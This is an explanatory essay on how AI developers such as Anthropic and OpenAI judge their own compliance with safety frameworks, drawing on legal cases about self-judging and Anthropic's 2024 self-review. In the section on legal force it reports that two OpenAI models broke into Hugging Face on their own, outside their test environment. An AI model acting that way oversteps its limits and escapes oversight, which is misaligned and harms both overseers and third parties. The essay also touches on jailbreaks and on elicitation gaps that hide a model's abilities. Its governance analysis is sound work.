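# AI developers as judges of their own safety framework compliance

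## How AI developers decide whether they kept their own safety rules

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it assesses severe risks from its models and what it will do about them. These risks include help with biological weapons, automated cyberattacks on critical systems and the loss of human control over an AI. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published its Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have since written their own.

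A safety framework is largely a set of promises, and someone eventually has to decide whether the company kept them. This decision, called a compliance judgement, covers both what the company did and what its promises meant. Most of the people who make these judgements work for the company or sit on its board.

### A promise with a condition

The simplest promise in a framework has two halves: if a model reaches a stated ability, a stated protection must be in place before release. The stated ability is a capability threshold, the level at which the company owes stronger protections or more review. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with a general promise of this kind, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. A simplified clause might read:

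> If a model can significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, the company will have filters against such help in place before releasing the model.

The threshold here is shortened from one in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Anthropic pairs it with protections that include classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous exchanges), controls on which trusted users may bypass the classifiers, and continual testing for jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards). In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI sets a similar threshold for help to novices and promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high until the company has added enough protection.

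Applying the clause takes four steps, even though it looks simple. Someone must interpret it, find the facts, decide whether the company complied, and choose a remedy. One person may do all four in an afternoon, but a company can avoid a breach at any of them, in good faith or bad.

### Four acts of judgement

Before testing a model, a company has to interpret its threshold by deciding what to compare the model's help with. It could compare the model with other chatbots a student can already use, find that it adds little, and conclude that it has not reached the threshold, no matter how dangerous all of these models have become. Both companies have ruled out this comparison by using earlier baselines. OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic, in its separate threshold for novel weapons, uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

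The word "releases" leaves more room for interpretation. If it means sale to the general public, the clause does not yet apply when the company gives an unfiltered model to its own staff or selected customers. In October 2024 Anthropic wrote a similar distinction into its policy. Systems open to everyone still had to pass intensive red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards, but for internal use, safety testing and "sufficiently trusted users" the company required only access controls and monitoring. There is a decent reason for this, since safety researchers need to work with unfiltered models. But someone has to decide who counts as sufficiently trusted, and at Anthropic the Responsible Scaling Officer, who implements the policy, also makes the judgement calls about what it means.

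The company then has to establish the facts, which in the example are whether the model can give the help and whether the filters work. Its staff normally choose the tests for both, run most of them and decide how much effort to put into them. That effort matters a great deal, because a model may fail at a task until testers find the right prompts and tools, so a weak attempt can give a dangerous model the same low score as a harmless one.

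Fixed tests would narrow this discretion. Anthropic had some but gave several up in the October 2024 revision. It dropped rules about spending 1% of compute on drawing out a model's abilities and keeping a sixfold buffer, and it replaced tests named in advance with a requirement for an affirmative case that a model is far enough from the threshold. It had good reasons, since a test written last year can miss a new danger or be far stricter than the real threshold of concern. But an outsider can easily check whether a company ran a named test and stayed under a named score, while judging an affirmative case takes an expert. OpenAI likewise describes its finding on a threshold as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Discretion can also favour caution. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as over a threshold without direct evidence that they had reached it,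 because it could not rule the possibility out.

Now suppose that the model does pass the threshold, and that the filters stop most attempts but a determined user gets through within a day. People would disagree about whether filters were "in place", and the company can approve the release without recording an answer. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the deployment plans that follow from it, so the same people judge the protections and decide whether the product ships. Roughly once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it kept to the policy, but that review covers procedure and not substantive outcomes. In this example, the reviewer would check that staff wrote the required report and sent it to the board, but not whether the filters were good enough.

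A company that finds a breach must still decide how to respond. It can withdraw the model, strengthen the filters, tell the public, or note the lapse and carry on. Some promises are worded so that a lapse doesn't necessarily break them. Anthropic promises either to keep its practice in line with the protections described in its Risk Reports, its periodic assessments of its models' dangers, or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". If the filters went down for a week and the next Risk Report mentioned it, the company would have kept that promise. Anthropic adds that it should make a strong attempt to stop lasting changes from significantly raising the risk. OpenAI plans to respond to any failure to follow the European Union's code for AI models by writing and carrying out a remediation plan, and by updating its framework "as appropriate", so its response may include changing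 its own rules.

### Changing the clause

The surest way for a company to avoid breaching a clause is to amend it before anyone applies it. For example, a company that knows its filters will be late can replace "significantly help" with a higher threshold, or delete "before it releases the model", and then release on schedule without breaking the rule.

Developers often amend their safety rules, and most amendments have a reasonable explanation. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers covered by its ASL-3 security standard, which is tied to thresholds like the one in the example. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the amended version excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders. Anthropic argued that the weapons risk came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, that a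 jailbreak was more likely than a theft to make this possible, and that the few employees able to steal a model did not change the risk much. That may well be right, but a standard that covers fewer attackers is also easier to meet.

When a developer rewords a safety rule, outsiders sometimes have no easy way to tell whether it is clarifying what the rule always meant or changing it. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Discussion had raised the case in which overall progress is steady or slowing, yet much faster than it would be without AI tools. Anthropic decided that this case would not count, explaining that it meant the threshold to capture the onset of runaway self-improvement and had found that idea difficult to pin down.

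The largest change came in February 2026. Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. In version 3.0, the company separated what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it declined to commit to the industry-wide part unilaterally. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

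A company may have a sound reason to withdraw a promise, but people who took a job or gave their support because of it have still lost something. Nobody can find a company in breach of a clause it has removed. Some of what Anthropic added in 2026 is also deliberately less binding. It describes the goals in its new safety roadmap as "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and it will publicly grade itself against them.

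Publishing amendments to a safety framework makes them harder to abuse. Anthropic records each change in a public log, so readers can compare the date of an edit with the date of the decision it affected. Who approves amendments also matters, because a framework would restrain executives very little if the same two could propose and adopt changes to it.

### Who does the judging

AI developers divide the work of applying their safety frameworks among several people and groups. An officer runs the framework day to day, as the Responsible Scaling Officer does at Anthropic. A staff advisory group, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and the protections and recommends a course to the company's leaders. The chief executive often makes the final decision on a release, alone or with the officer. A board committee of directors oversees safety decisions, and OpenAI's Safety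 and Security Committee can halt a release. A trust holds powers over the company from outside its management. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in the company, elect a majority of its directors. Finally, a reporting channel lets employees who suspect a violation tell someone who has a duty to investigate, since decision-makers may otherwise never learn the facts.

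The bodies that oversee these decisions differ in power more than their titles suggest. A decision-maker must hear an advisory recommendation but may reject it, whereas a company's executives cannot override a binding veto. For example, a chief executive can release a model even if a staff group urges holding it back until the filters improve, but not if a board committee with a binding veto refuses. Changes to Anthropic's policy involve both kinds of power. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose an amendment, and the board must approve it and consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can advise on the amendment but not block it.

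Even a binding veto can be weak in practice. Its holders may hear of a release too late, see only the evidence that management selects, or owe their position to the person whose decision they are reviewing. So for each body, it matters who appoints, pays, informs and can remove its members.

### Legal force

Some developers are now legally required to follow their own frameworks. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026, a large developer must publish a framework for its most advanced models and comply with it, or face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes the same duty from 1 January 2027. On 17 November 2026, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). In the European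 Union, providers can meet duties under the binding AI Act by following the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

Companies nevertheless make the first judgement about their own compliance, and usually the only one. Under SB 53 they write the frameworks they must obey, and they may change them if they publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve a release. Only the attorney general can sue over a violation, and would first have to learn of it, most likely from the company's own reports or from an employee. The legal duty may not cover the best-known promises. OpenAI wrote a separate framework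 for SB 53 and the European code while keeping its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic calls its RSP voluntary and uses other documents to address legal requirements that go beyond it.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design and carry out their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to verify their claims. Verification has been patchy so far. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own, outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to Gao Ya's report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). California's SB 53 did not cover the first hacks by rogue AI systems,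 including OpenAI's, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the gap a mistake.

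## The objection that no one should judge their own case

The obvious objection to these arrangements is the old legal maxim that no one should be a judge in their own case (*nemo iudex in causa sua*). Courts developed the maxim for judges who can fine and jail people, so whether it applies to a company's promises depends on the reasons behind it.

### Four cases

Thomas Bonham, a doctor with a Cambridge degree, began practising in London in 1606 without a licence from the College of Physicians. The college fined him and, when he carried on, jailed him. He sued for false imprisonment and won. One reason Chief Justice Coke gave in *Dr. Bonham's Case* (1610) was that the college's censors, who enforced its rules, could not be judges, ministers and parties at once. They passed sentence, issued the summons and had a claim to half of the money forfeited.

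Two centuries later, the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, upheld a ruling in favour of a canal company while owning several thousand pounds of its shares. The landowner on the other side did not know about the shares. In *Dimes v Proprietors of Grand Junction Canal and others* (1852), the House of Lords set Cottenham's decree aside without asking whether the shares had influenced him. Lord Campbell thought it unimaginable that they had, but he wanted lower courts to learn that a judge must avoid even the appearance of such an influence.

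The American cases involve more everyday financial interests. In the 1920s Mayor Pugh of North College Hill, an Ohio village of about 1,100 people, tried people from across the county for breaking the state's alcohol ban. He collected $12 in costs for each conviction and nothing for an acquittal. In about seven months this brought him $696.35 on top of his salary, and the village took several thousand dollars in fines. When a majority of the village's voters petitioned against the scheme, he replied that he would keep the "liquor court" going if the village needed the money. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out a conviction from his court, even though the evidence against the defendant was strong. The justices accepted that many mayors would ignore $12, but they asked whether the procedure offered "a possible temptation to the average man as a judge".

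In the last case, a litigant helped to choose the judge. After a West Virginia jury ordered the coal company Massey to pay $50 million, its chief executive, Don Blankenship, spent about $3 million to help Brent Benjamin win a seat on the court that would hear the appeal, more than all of Benjamin's other supporters combined. Benjamin won, refused three times to step aside, and twice joined a 3–2 majority that overturned the verdict. In *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that Benjamin should not have heard the case. The majority reasoned that choosing the judge in one's own case raises much the same fear of bias as judging it oneself, and did not find that Benjamin was actually biased.

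These decisions rest on two worries. The first is actual bias, which will lead a judge with a stake to get more cases wrong. The judge needn't be dishonest, since judges can misread their own motives. The *Caperton* majority gave that as a reason not to rely on Benjamin's sincere search of his conscience. The second worry is public confidence, because people who know about the stake have less reason to believe the verdict, even when it is right. *Dimes* rests almost entirely on the second.

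Sound judgment and public confidence do not always go together. An honest safety officer with a large shareholding may judge well and convince nobody, while people may trust a panel of eminent outsiders that approves everything. Suspicion can also go too far. Chief Justice Roberts, dissenting in *Caperton*, listed forty questions that the majority had left open and predicted that groundless accusations of bias would harm confidence more than one judge's failure to step aside. AI developers could make a similar complaint, because the accusation that "they marked their own homework" is easy to make against any favourable verdict.

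### The argument against AI developers

A judgement requires a plaintiff, a defendant and a judge. Yale (1974), in *Iudex in Propria Causa*, traced the idea that these must be three different people back to the earliest writers on English law. When a developer rules on its own compliance, it is both defendant and judge, and there is usually no plaintiff. Bonham and the others at least knew they had lost and could take their complaint to a court, whereas someone whom a badly guarded model puts at risk will rarely know that anyone made a judgement.

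Spelled out, the argument against letting developers have the last word goes like this:

1. The developer, or someone it appoints and pays, decides whether it kept its framework.
2. A finding of breach would cost the developer something, such as a delayed release, a fine or a loss of trust.
3. Judges with a stake of this kind pass more breaches as compliant than judges without one.
4. Outsiders cannot see enough to catch the wrong verdicts.
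5. Someone without the stake could do the judging competently and at a bearable cost.
6. A developer owes the people it puts at risk verdicts that are accurate and that they have reason to believe.

The last of these claims is moral, but the others are empirical, and each may be true of one company or commitment and false of another. A company loses little by admitting that it published a report a week late, but a finding that its filters were inadequate could delay its main product. Outsiders can also check the publication date far more easily than the filters.

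The objection depends mainly on the claim that a stake makes judges more lenient. Courts presume this risk from the judge's position instead of requiring proof in each case, because such proof would almost never be available. That rule is sensible when another judge can take the case, but it doesn't show how much bias a particular stake produces. The best evidence of that comes from industries such as auditing, where companies have long chosen and paid the people who check them.

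The reasoning in the four cases applies to a developer judging its own voluntary promise, but none of the cases binds it. The American decisions apply the constitutional guarantee of due process, which limits what the state may do to people.

### Expertise and cost

Adrian Vermeule, a law professor at Harvard, thinks lawyers take the maxim much too seriously. In *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012), he called it a half-truth and listed places where American public law ignores it. Members of Congress set their own salaries. Federal judges rule on requests to remove them for bias. Many agencies write rules, investigate people for breaking them and then decide the cases. In 1975 the Supreme Court approved an arrangement similar to the one Coke had condemned, in which a state medical board investigated doctors, brought charges against them and suspended their licences.

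Vermeule's explanation is that impartiality has drawbacks. Outside judges take time and money, which is why local tennis tournaments let players call their own lines in the early rounds. Outsiders also tend to know less, since the people with a stake in a decision have the strongest reason to learn the facts. And whoever judges an institution gains power over it. The framers of the US Constitution refused to let the states pay members of Congress because they feared that the states would then control them. So Vermeule thinks it is never enough to point out that someone is judging their own case. One also has to ask whether any arrangement would avoid the conflict, and whether avoiding it would do more good than harm.

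Much of this applies to AI developers. To find out whether a model can help someone make a weapon, a company needs people who know the model well. A three-month review by an outside panel would be a significant delay, and a government with the final say could use that power to punish a company it disliked.

Developers' expertise is a better reason to hear from them than to let them decide whether they have complied. In American agencies, the staff who investigate and prosecute a case may not also adjudicate it, although the agency's heads may do both. A developer's engineers could likewise present their tests to someone with no stake in the launch. This would reduce the problem but not remove it, because that person would still depend on what the engineers chose to show.

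Vermeule's examples also have safeguards that most developers lack. Congressional pay is public, and Roger Sherman, one of the framers, worried that legislators would set it too low. A president may be able to abuse the pardon power, but Congress can impeach him. Each house of Congress can expel its own members, but only by a two-thirds vote. Vermeule calls such devices substitute protections. The designer leaves the decision with the interested party but changes the voting rule or the penalty. In the tennis example, each player can answer a bad call with another, yet Vermeule still expects self-serving calls to become more common as the match nears its end. A developer has no opponent who can retaliate in this way, and its temptation to judge in its own favor is likewise greatest when the most is at stake.

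His argument therefore defeats a flat ban on judging one's own case, but a developer that keeps the decision because of its expertise should still be able to say what replaces an independent judge.

Vermeule also quotes the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who observed that somebody always has the last word and so rules on whether their own view is acceptable. That is true, but having the last word is different from having a financial stake in the result. The lords who overruled Cottenham had the last word, but the objection to him was that he owned shares in the company.

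### When nobody else can judge

Judges sometimes hear a case despite having a personal interest in it because every possible replacement shares that interest. In *United States v. Will* (1980), a dispute over the pay of federal judges, all of them stood to gain or lose. The U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule of necessity, under which a judge with an interest must hear a case that nobody else can hear, since the parties would otherwise have no court to go to. A developer could similarly argue that only its own staff have full access to an unreleased model and can reach a decision in days.

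The strength of this argument depends on why there is nobody else. The federal judges could not have found a disinterested colleague. A developer's staff are often the only people with access because the developer has given it to no one else, and a company can't reasonably plead a necessity that it created. Anthropic already commissions outsiders to review whether it followed its procedures, so it can open its records when it wants to. Some secrecy is justified, for example over test results that would help someone build a weapon. That is a reason to vet the outside judge and restrict what they may repeat.

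*Dimes* illustrates a sensible limit on necessity, which covered only the step that moved the dispute to someone else. The landowner could not appeal to the House of Lords until the Lord Chancellor, Cottenham, had formally enrolled the lower judge's decree. The Lords treated his enrolment as valid for the purpose of bringing the appeal, although his judgment in the case could not stand. On that model, a developer's staff would make an urgent decision themselves, record the evidence, and have someone without a stake review the decision.

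Vermeule doubts even the courts' version of the rule. He suggests that if no unbiased judge exists, perhaps the case should not go ahead. A developer would then have to hold back a model until somebody else could assess it. Waiting could be very expensive while rivals carry on, but it is usually possible. A company that says it had no choice but to judge itself has generally chosen not to wait.

### Promises that a company can withdraw

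A developer might reply instead that its framework is voluntary. Nobody forced Anthropic or OpenAI to publish one in 2023, and in 2026 Anthropic gave up its original commitment to pause. On this view, a company that may cancel a promise altogether may also judge it leniently, since that is a smaller liberty.

A restaurant may stop advertising its food as nut-free, but it may not serve nuts while still advertising it that way. The analogy doesn't have to be exact to show what is wrong here.

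A company's right to cancel a promise doesn't include a right to misreport whether the promise was kept. Employees can leave, customers can go elsewhere and legislators can step in when a company withdraws a promise publicly, but they all go on relying on a protection that isn't there if it reports a breach as compliance. Laws such as SB 53 have also made some of these promises less voluntary.

The reply raises a real incentive problem. If a strict outsider judges every commitment, companies may make fewer of them, or word them so vaguely that nobody could break them. Strict judging would then protect no one. How often this happens is an empirical question, but the risk is plausible.

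### What a clean verdict is worth

Suppose a developer makes 100 commitments and breaks 20 of them. Its judge recognizes every kept commitment but passes some breaches as compliant. The table compares a strict judge with a lenient one.

| Out of 100 commitments | Judge who passes 10% of breaches | Judge who passes 80% of breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Kept, and reported as kept | 80 | 80 |
| Broken, but reported as kept | 2 | 16 |
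| All clean verdicts | 82 | 96 |
| Chance that a clean verdict hides a breach | 2 ÷ 82 = 2.4% | 16 ÷ 96 = 16.7% |
| Breaches admitted | 18 | 4 |

The general formula follows from the same count. Let *b* be the share of commitments that the company breaks and *m* the share of breaches that the judge passes. Hidden breaches make up *b* × *m* of all commitments, and kept commitments make up 1 − *b*. Together these are all the clean verdicts, so:

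> Chance of a breach after a clean verdict = *bm* ÷ (*bm* + 1 − *b*)

An outsider would put the chance of a breach at 20% before hearing any verdict. A clean verdict from the strict judge cuts this to 2.4%, while one from the lenient judge barely changes it. If *m* is 1, the judge passes everything, and a clean verdict leaves the chance at 20%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true values for any developer.

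Small doubts about individual verdicts add up over a whole framework. If a company receives clean verdicts on all 20 of its commitments, and the chances that it broke each one are independent, the probability that it broke at least one is 39% with the strict judge and 97% with the lenient one.

The formula also shows why public confidence matters to an honest company. An outsider who thinks the judge is equally likely to be strict or lenient should put the chance of a hidden breach at 18 in 178, or about 10%. A company with a strict judge therefore gets much less credit than it deserves and would gain from making the judge's independence easy to see.

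Admissions are different because the judge in this example never reports a kept commitment as broken, so an admission proves a breach no matter how lenient the judge is. If the judge wrongly reported 1% of kept commitments as broken, an admission from the lenient judge would still mean a breach about 83% of the time, because there would be 4 admissions of real breaches and 0.8 false alarms. Admissions are believable because a company has many reasons to hide a breach and few to invent one.

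A company can exploit this by admitting only minor breaches. Suppose that 15 of the 20 breaches are minor, such as late paperwork, and 5 are serious. One judge admits all the minor breaches and hides all the serious ones. Another admits three-quarters of each kind. Both admit 15 breaches and issue 85 clean verdicts, so they look equally candid to anyone who only counts admissions. But the selective judge is hiding a serious breach in 5.9% of its clean verdicts, compared with 1.5% for the even-handed one. The selective judge's admissions are true, but they reveal little about how it would treat a breach that threatened a launch.

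### Five questions about a judge

Outsiders can't observe how many breaches a judge lets through. The courts in *Tumey* and *Caperton* faced a similar problem and examined the judge's position instead of the judge's state of mind. Outsiders can do the same for any body that judges an AI developer's compliance by asking five questions. The questions concern how much to trust its verdict, not whether the verdict binds the company.

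1. Who appoints it? Blankenship had no need to strike a deal with Benjamin for the Supreme Court to see a danger. A developer that picks its judge can pick someone sympathetic and never ask for a favour.

2. Who can remove it? In 2011 Arizona's governor and state senate fired the chair of an independent commission that drew electoral districts, and the governor accused the chair of favouring Democrats. As Vermeule points out, the threat of dismissal also restrains commissioners whom nobody ever fires.

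3. Who pays it? "Those who pay are the masters of those who are paid," Alexander Hamilton told the framers. Shares count as well as salary, and so does responsibility for the organisation's income. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), extended *Tumey* to a mayor who kept none of the fines himself but had to look after the town's finances. Nor does working for free settle the matter. The House of Lords (1999) set aside its own ruling against the former Chilean ruler Augusto Pinochet because one of the judges, Lord Hoffmann, was an unpaid director of a charity tied to Amnesty International, which had argued against Pinochet in the case. A safety officer who believes deeply in the company's mission may have a stake of this kind.

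4. What does it get to see? A breach that the judge never hears about passes as compliant, so the formula treats honest ignorance exactly like bias. This question can pull against the others, because the people most independent of a company often know the least about it.

5. Does it publish its reasons? A bare verdict asks outsiders to trust the judge. Published reasons let them check the evidence and the reading of the rule, and notice when a company confesses to late paperwork and says nothing about its filters.

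## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and the company's 2024 review of itself

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who interprets its RSP, is one of the company's founders. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, took the post in October 2024. He succeeded Sam McCandlish, then the chief technology officer and also a co-founder, according to Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). NeuronFeed's short profile *Jared Kaplan* still listed him in the post in mid-2026, and Anthropic does not appear to have named anyone else since.

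### One officer, six duties

Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July 2026, lists six duties for the RSO. The RSO approves decisions to develop or deploy models, makes judgement calls about what the policy means, receives employees' reports of possible violations, and proposes amendments. The RSO also checks major contracts against the policy and makes sure there are enough resources to carry the policy out.

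Many companies have someone who does one or two of these things, but combining them causes trouble. Suppose an engineer reports that her team skipped a test of the filters before a launch. The RSO, who approved the launch, may also receive her report and decide whether the policy required the test. If the policy's wording proves awkward, the RSO can join the chief executive in proposing new wording. The RSO's roles come close to the mix that Coke condemned in Bonham's case. Anthropic partly addresses this by requiring that when a report concerns the RSO's own conduct, at least one recipient be a board member.

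The RSO's job was slightly broader in 2025. In version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic made the RSO responsible for "reducing catastrophic risk", mainly through the policy, whereas the role now covers implementing the policy. The RSO could also order a full assessment of a model when the ordinary rules did not require one, or limit further training of a model that fell just short of a threshold. Anthropic removed both powers when it dropped the testing schedule they were part of.

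Another deletion is smaller but may matter more to outsiders. Under version 2.2, if the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, the company would follow the judgement of the RSO or the chief executive and then aim to clear up the ambiguity in the next update. Readers could therefore hope to learn of a ruling by comparing versions. The RSO still makes such rulings under version 3.4, but Anthropic no longer says it will aim to clarify the policy afterwards.

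### From draft to decision

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models the company has released and any internal models that it thinks pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway research than those in earlier reports.

The company's specialists assess the risks and write the draft. They then ask colleagues for criticism, especially of weak methods and missing evidence, and usually consult outside experts they trust. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also includes Claude's review of the section on misalignment, the danger that an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. The draft and the criticism go to the chief executive and the RSO, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the models. They are required to send the report, their decision and the internal criticism to the board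 and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after they have approved the report.

Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the RSO had to share a decision to deploy with the board and the trust "before moving forward". Under version 3.4, they must share it "promptly" after approval, and the procedure does not guarantee that directors hear of it before a launch. A director who has doubts but learns of the decision only after the launch can no longer ask for a delay and has to ask the company to withdraw a product that customers are already using, which is much harder.

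Risk Reports don't coincide with model releases, so Anthropic makes some decisions between reports. When it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model. If the model is for internal use only, Anthropic must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model poses significantly greater risks. The next Risk Report must also discuss whether earlier decisions to use such models internally still look reasonable. The chief executive and the RSO approve that report too, so they sign off on the company's account of their own past decisions.

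Anthropic might conclude that AI systems like its own pose a high risk to the world, but go ahead because rival models would pose much of that risk anyway. If this comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision, the two of them cannot decide alone, and both the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report.

The exception is valuable, but the chief executive and the RSO have a lot of influence over whether it applies. If they approve a report that finds the overall risk low, Anthropic needs neither the argument about rivals nor the board's vote. An executive in a hurry therefore has a reason to prefer that finding. GovAI suggested a simpler trigger, requiring board approval before Anthropic deploys any model above a certain capability level. Someone would still have to measure capability, but executives could no longer avoid the vote by choosing a different argument.

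The policy also leaves open what happens when the chief executive and the RSO disagree. Both must approve a release, so either should be able to stop it, but it is harder to know whether an RSO could hold out against a determined chief executive. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) asked how the company would settle disagreements among management, the board and the trust, and who makes sure that the required approvals come first. He recommended that anyone who overrides a pause put their name and reasons on record before the release.

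### How independent is the RSO?

The policy describes the RSO as "a designated member of staff", but Anthropic does not specify who makes the designation, how long it lasts or who can end it. On paper, the RSO therefore has no protection against a chief executive who wants someone more agreeable in the role.

Kaplan has some protection as one of seven co-founders who together control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, under arrangements described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Pushing him aside would be far more awkward than replacing a compliance manager hired last year. But the next RSO may not be a founder, and even Kaplan's position gives him independence only from the chief executive, not from the company.

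Anthropic pays Kaplan as RSO, and his wealth depends heavily on the company's success because he is a co-founder. He also has a conflict that would remain even if he owned no shares, because he is chief science officer and shares responsibility for the research behind the models he helps decide are safe enough to release. The mayor in *Ward v. Monroeville* had the same kind of conflict.

The Responsible Scaling Officer's greatest strength as a judge of compliance is his access to information. He sees the full Risk Report and the criticism of it, and employees can report suspected violations to him directly. An outside reviewer is unlikely to know as much about an unreleased model.

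Anthropic's record on publishing reasons is mixed. It publishes Risk Reports, and a July 2026 update requires it to disclose every redaction in them. The same update reduced the number of employees entitled to the fully unredacted version from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200. Anthropic said some of the material was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. That still leaves many potential critics, but they can judge only what is in the report, and the RSO has no duty to publish rulings on what the policy means.

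Anthropic thinks the best long-run solution is probably for third parties to decide whether the safety arguments of all the leading developers are adequate. For now it promises only to work towards regular outside reviews of its Risk Reports, because no well-established organisations do this work. GovAI replied that Anthropic could help create such organisations by committing to hire them.

### The October 2024 review

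After a year under its first RSP, Anthropic reviewed its compliance and published the results alongside version 2.0. It found "a small number of instances" in which it had not met the full letter of the requirements. The findings, which are still on Anthropic's page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), are the clearest example of the company finding fault with its own compliance.

In the simplest lapse, Anthropic finished its latest round of testing three days late under a policy that required a round every three months. It said the extra days let its teams test the models better. The new policy clarified how to count the interval and lengthened it to six months, because Anthropic had found that testing every three months reduced the quality of the tests. That is a sensible reason for a longer interval, but a three-day delay would not justify the change by itself.

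Anthropic had also changed its test of autonomy, which measures how well a model can carry out long tasks without help. The company replaced the placeholder tasks named in the first RSP with others that it considered a stronger test of work that takes an expert two to eight hours. On one reading of the policy, it should have amended the text first. Better tests are welcome, and the lapse appears to be only procedural.

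But version 2.0 also changed the consequences of a model succeeding at such tasks. A model able to copy itself and adapt on its own would have triggered stricter protections under the old policy, but would only prompt more testing and faster preparation under the new one. Anthropic said it no longer believed that these abilities, at the level it had first considered, required the stricter protections.

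The most serious lapse was that some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, which are ways of drawing out what a model can do. Examples include chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and best-of-N sampling, in which the model makes several attempts and the tester keeps the best one.

These techniques can change a result completely. Imagine a model that succeeds at a dangerous task on 10% of its attempts. A tester who lets it try once will most likely record a failure. If the model gets ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

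> 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

Someone trying to build a weapon would try more than once, but would still need a way to recognise the successful answer. Anthropic said that an internal report had disclosed the gaps and that the company had begun to track such gaps systematically. It also said it considered the risk of badly underestimating its models low.

The last lapse involved the first RSP's sixfold scaling buffer, which called for tests to give warning early enough that a model would remain below the dangerous level even after a sixfold scale-up. In one area, which it did not name, Anthropic had not explicitly designed its tests to establish this buffer. It relied instead on observation and rough predictions because it had no technique that could predict the buffer with confidence. The company thought this acceptable while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but added that numerical predictions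 might become necessary later. Version 2.0 called only for informal estimates.

Anthropic concluded that all four lapses posed "minimal risk to the safety of our models". This was probably right, since the models of 2024 were much weaker than today's and nobody has traced any harm to a late or incomplete test. But Anthropic published little evidence for its conclusion. It could have measured how much the missing techniques mattered by repeating the tests with them and comparing the scores, but the review contains no such comparison.

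The review still deserves some credit for admitting weak elicitation, when Anthropic could have looked candid by admitting only the three-day delay. Weak elicitation is the more damaging admission because it casts doubt on the test results that justified earlier releases, and outsiders would have struggled to discover it themselves.

Anthropic concluded from the review that it needed to track its compliance better and make its policies more flexible. These goals conflict, because a flexible rule is harder to break and a breach of it is harder to notice. If an RSP requires an informal estimate, for instance, almost any estimate will satisfy it. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must still review its implementation of the policy regularly, but it has not promised to publish the findings.

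A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* saw version 2.0 as a step backwards. The commenter argued that because the tests were no longer fixed in advance, stronger protections depended on the personal judgement of Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Kaplan. The commenter also thought little of the first version because Anthropic could decide after the fact that a test had been too cautious.

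### Amending the policy before it applies

Anthropic issued nine versions of the RSP between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months of that period. Many of the changes were minor, and some made the policy stricter. Three of the larger changes removed or narrowed a requirement shortly before it would have applied, or might have.

Anthropic had originally promised to define the tests for each AI Safety Level, or ASL, by the time it developed models at the level below. It dropped this promise in March 2025, explaining that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups and that it would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its protections. Two months later, it activated its ASL-3 protections for the first time. Under the original promise, it would then have had to give the public its tests for ASL-4. Anthropic had not ignored the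 next level, since the March update added or separated out some higher thresholds, but a threshold only describes a worrying ability, and a test is needed to tell whether a model has it.

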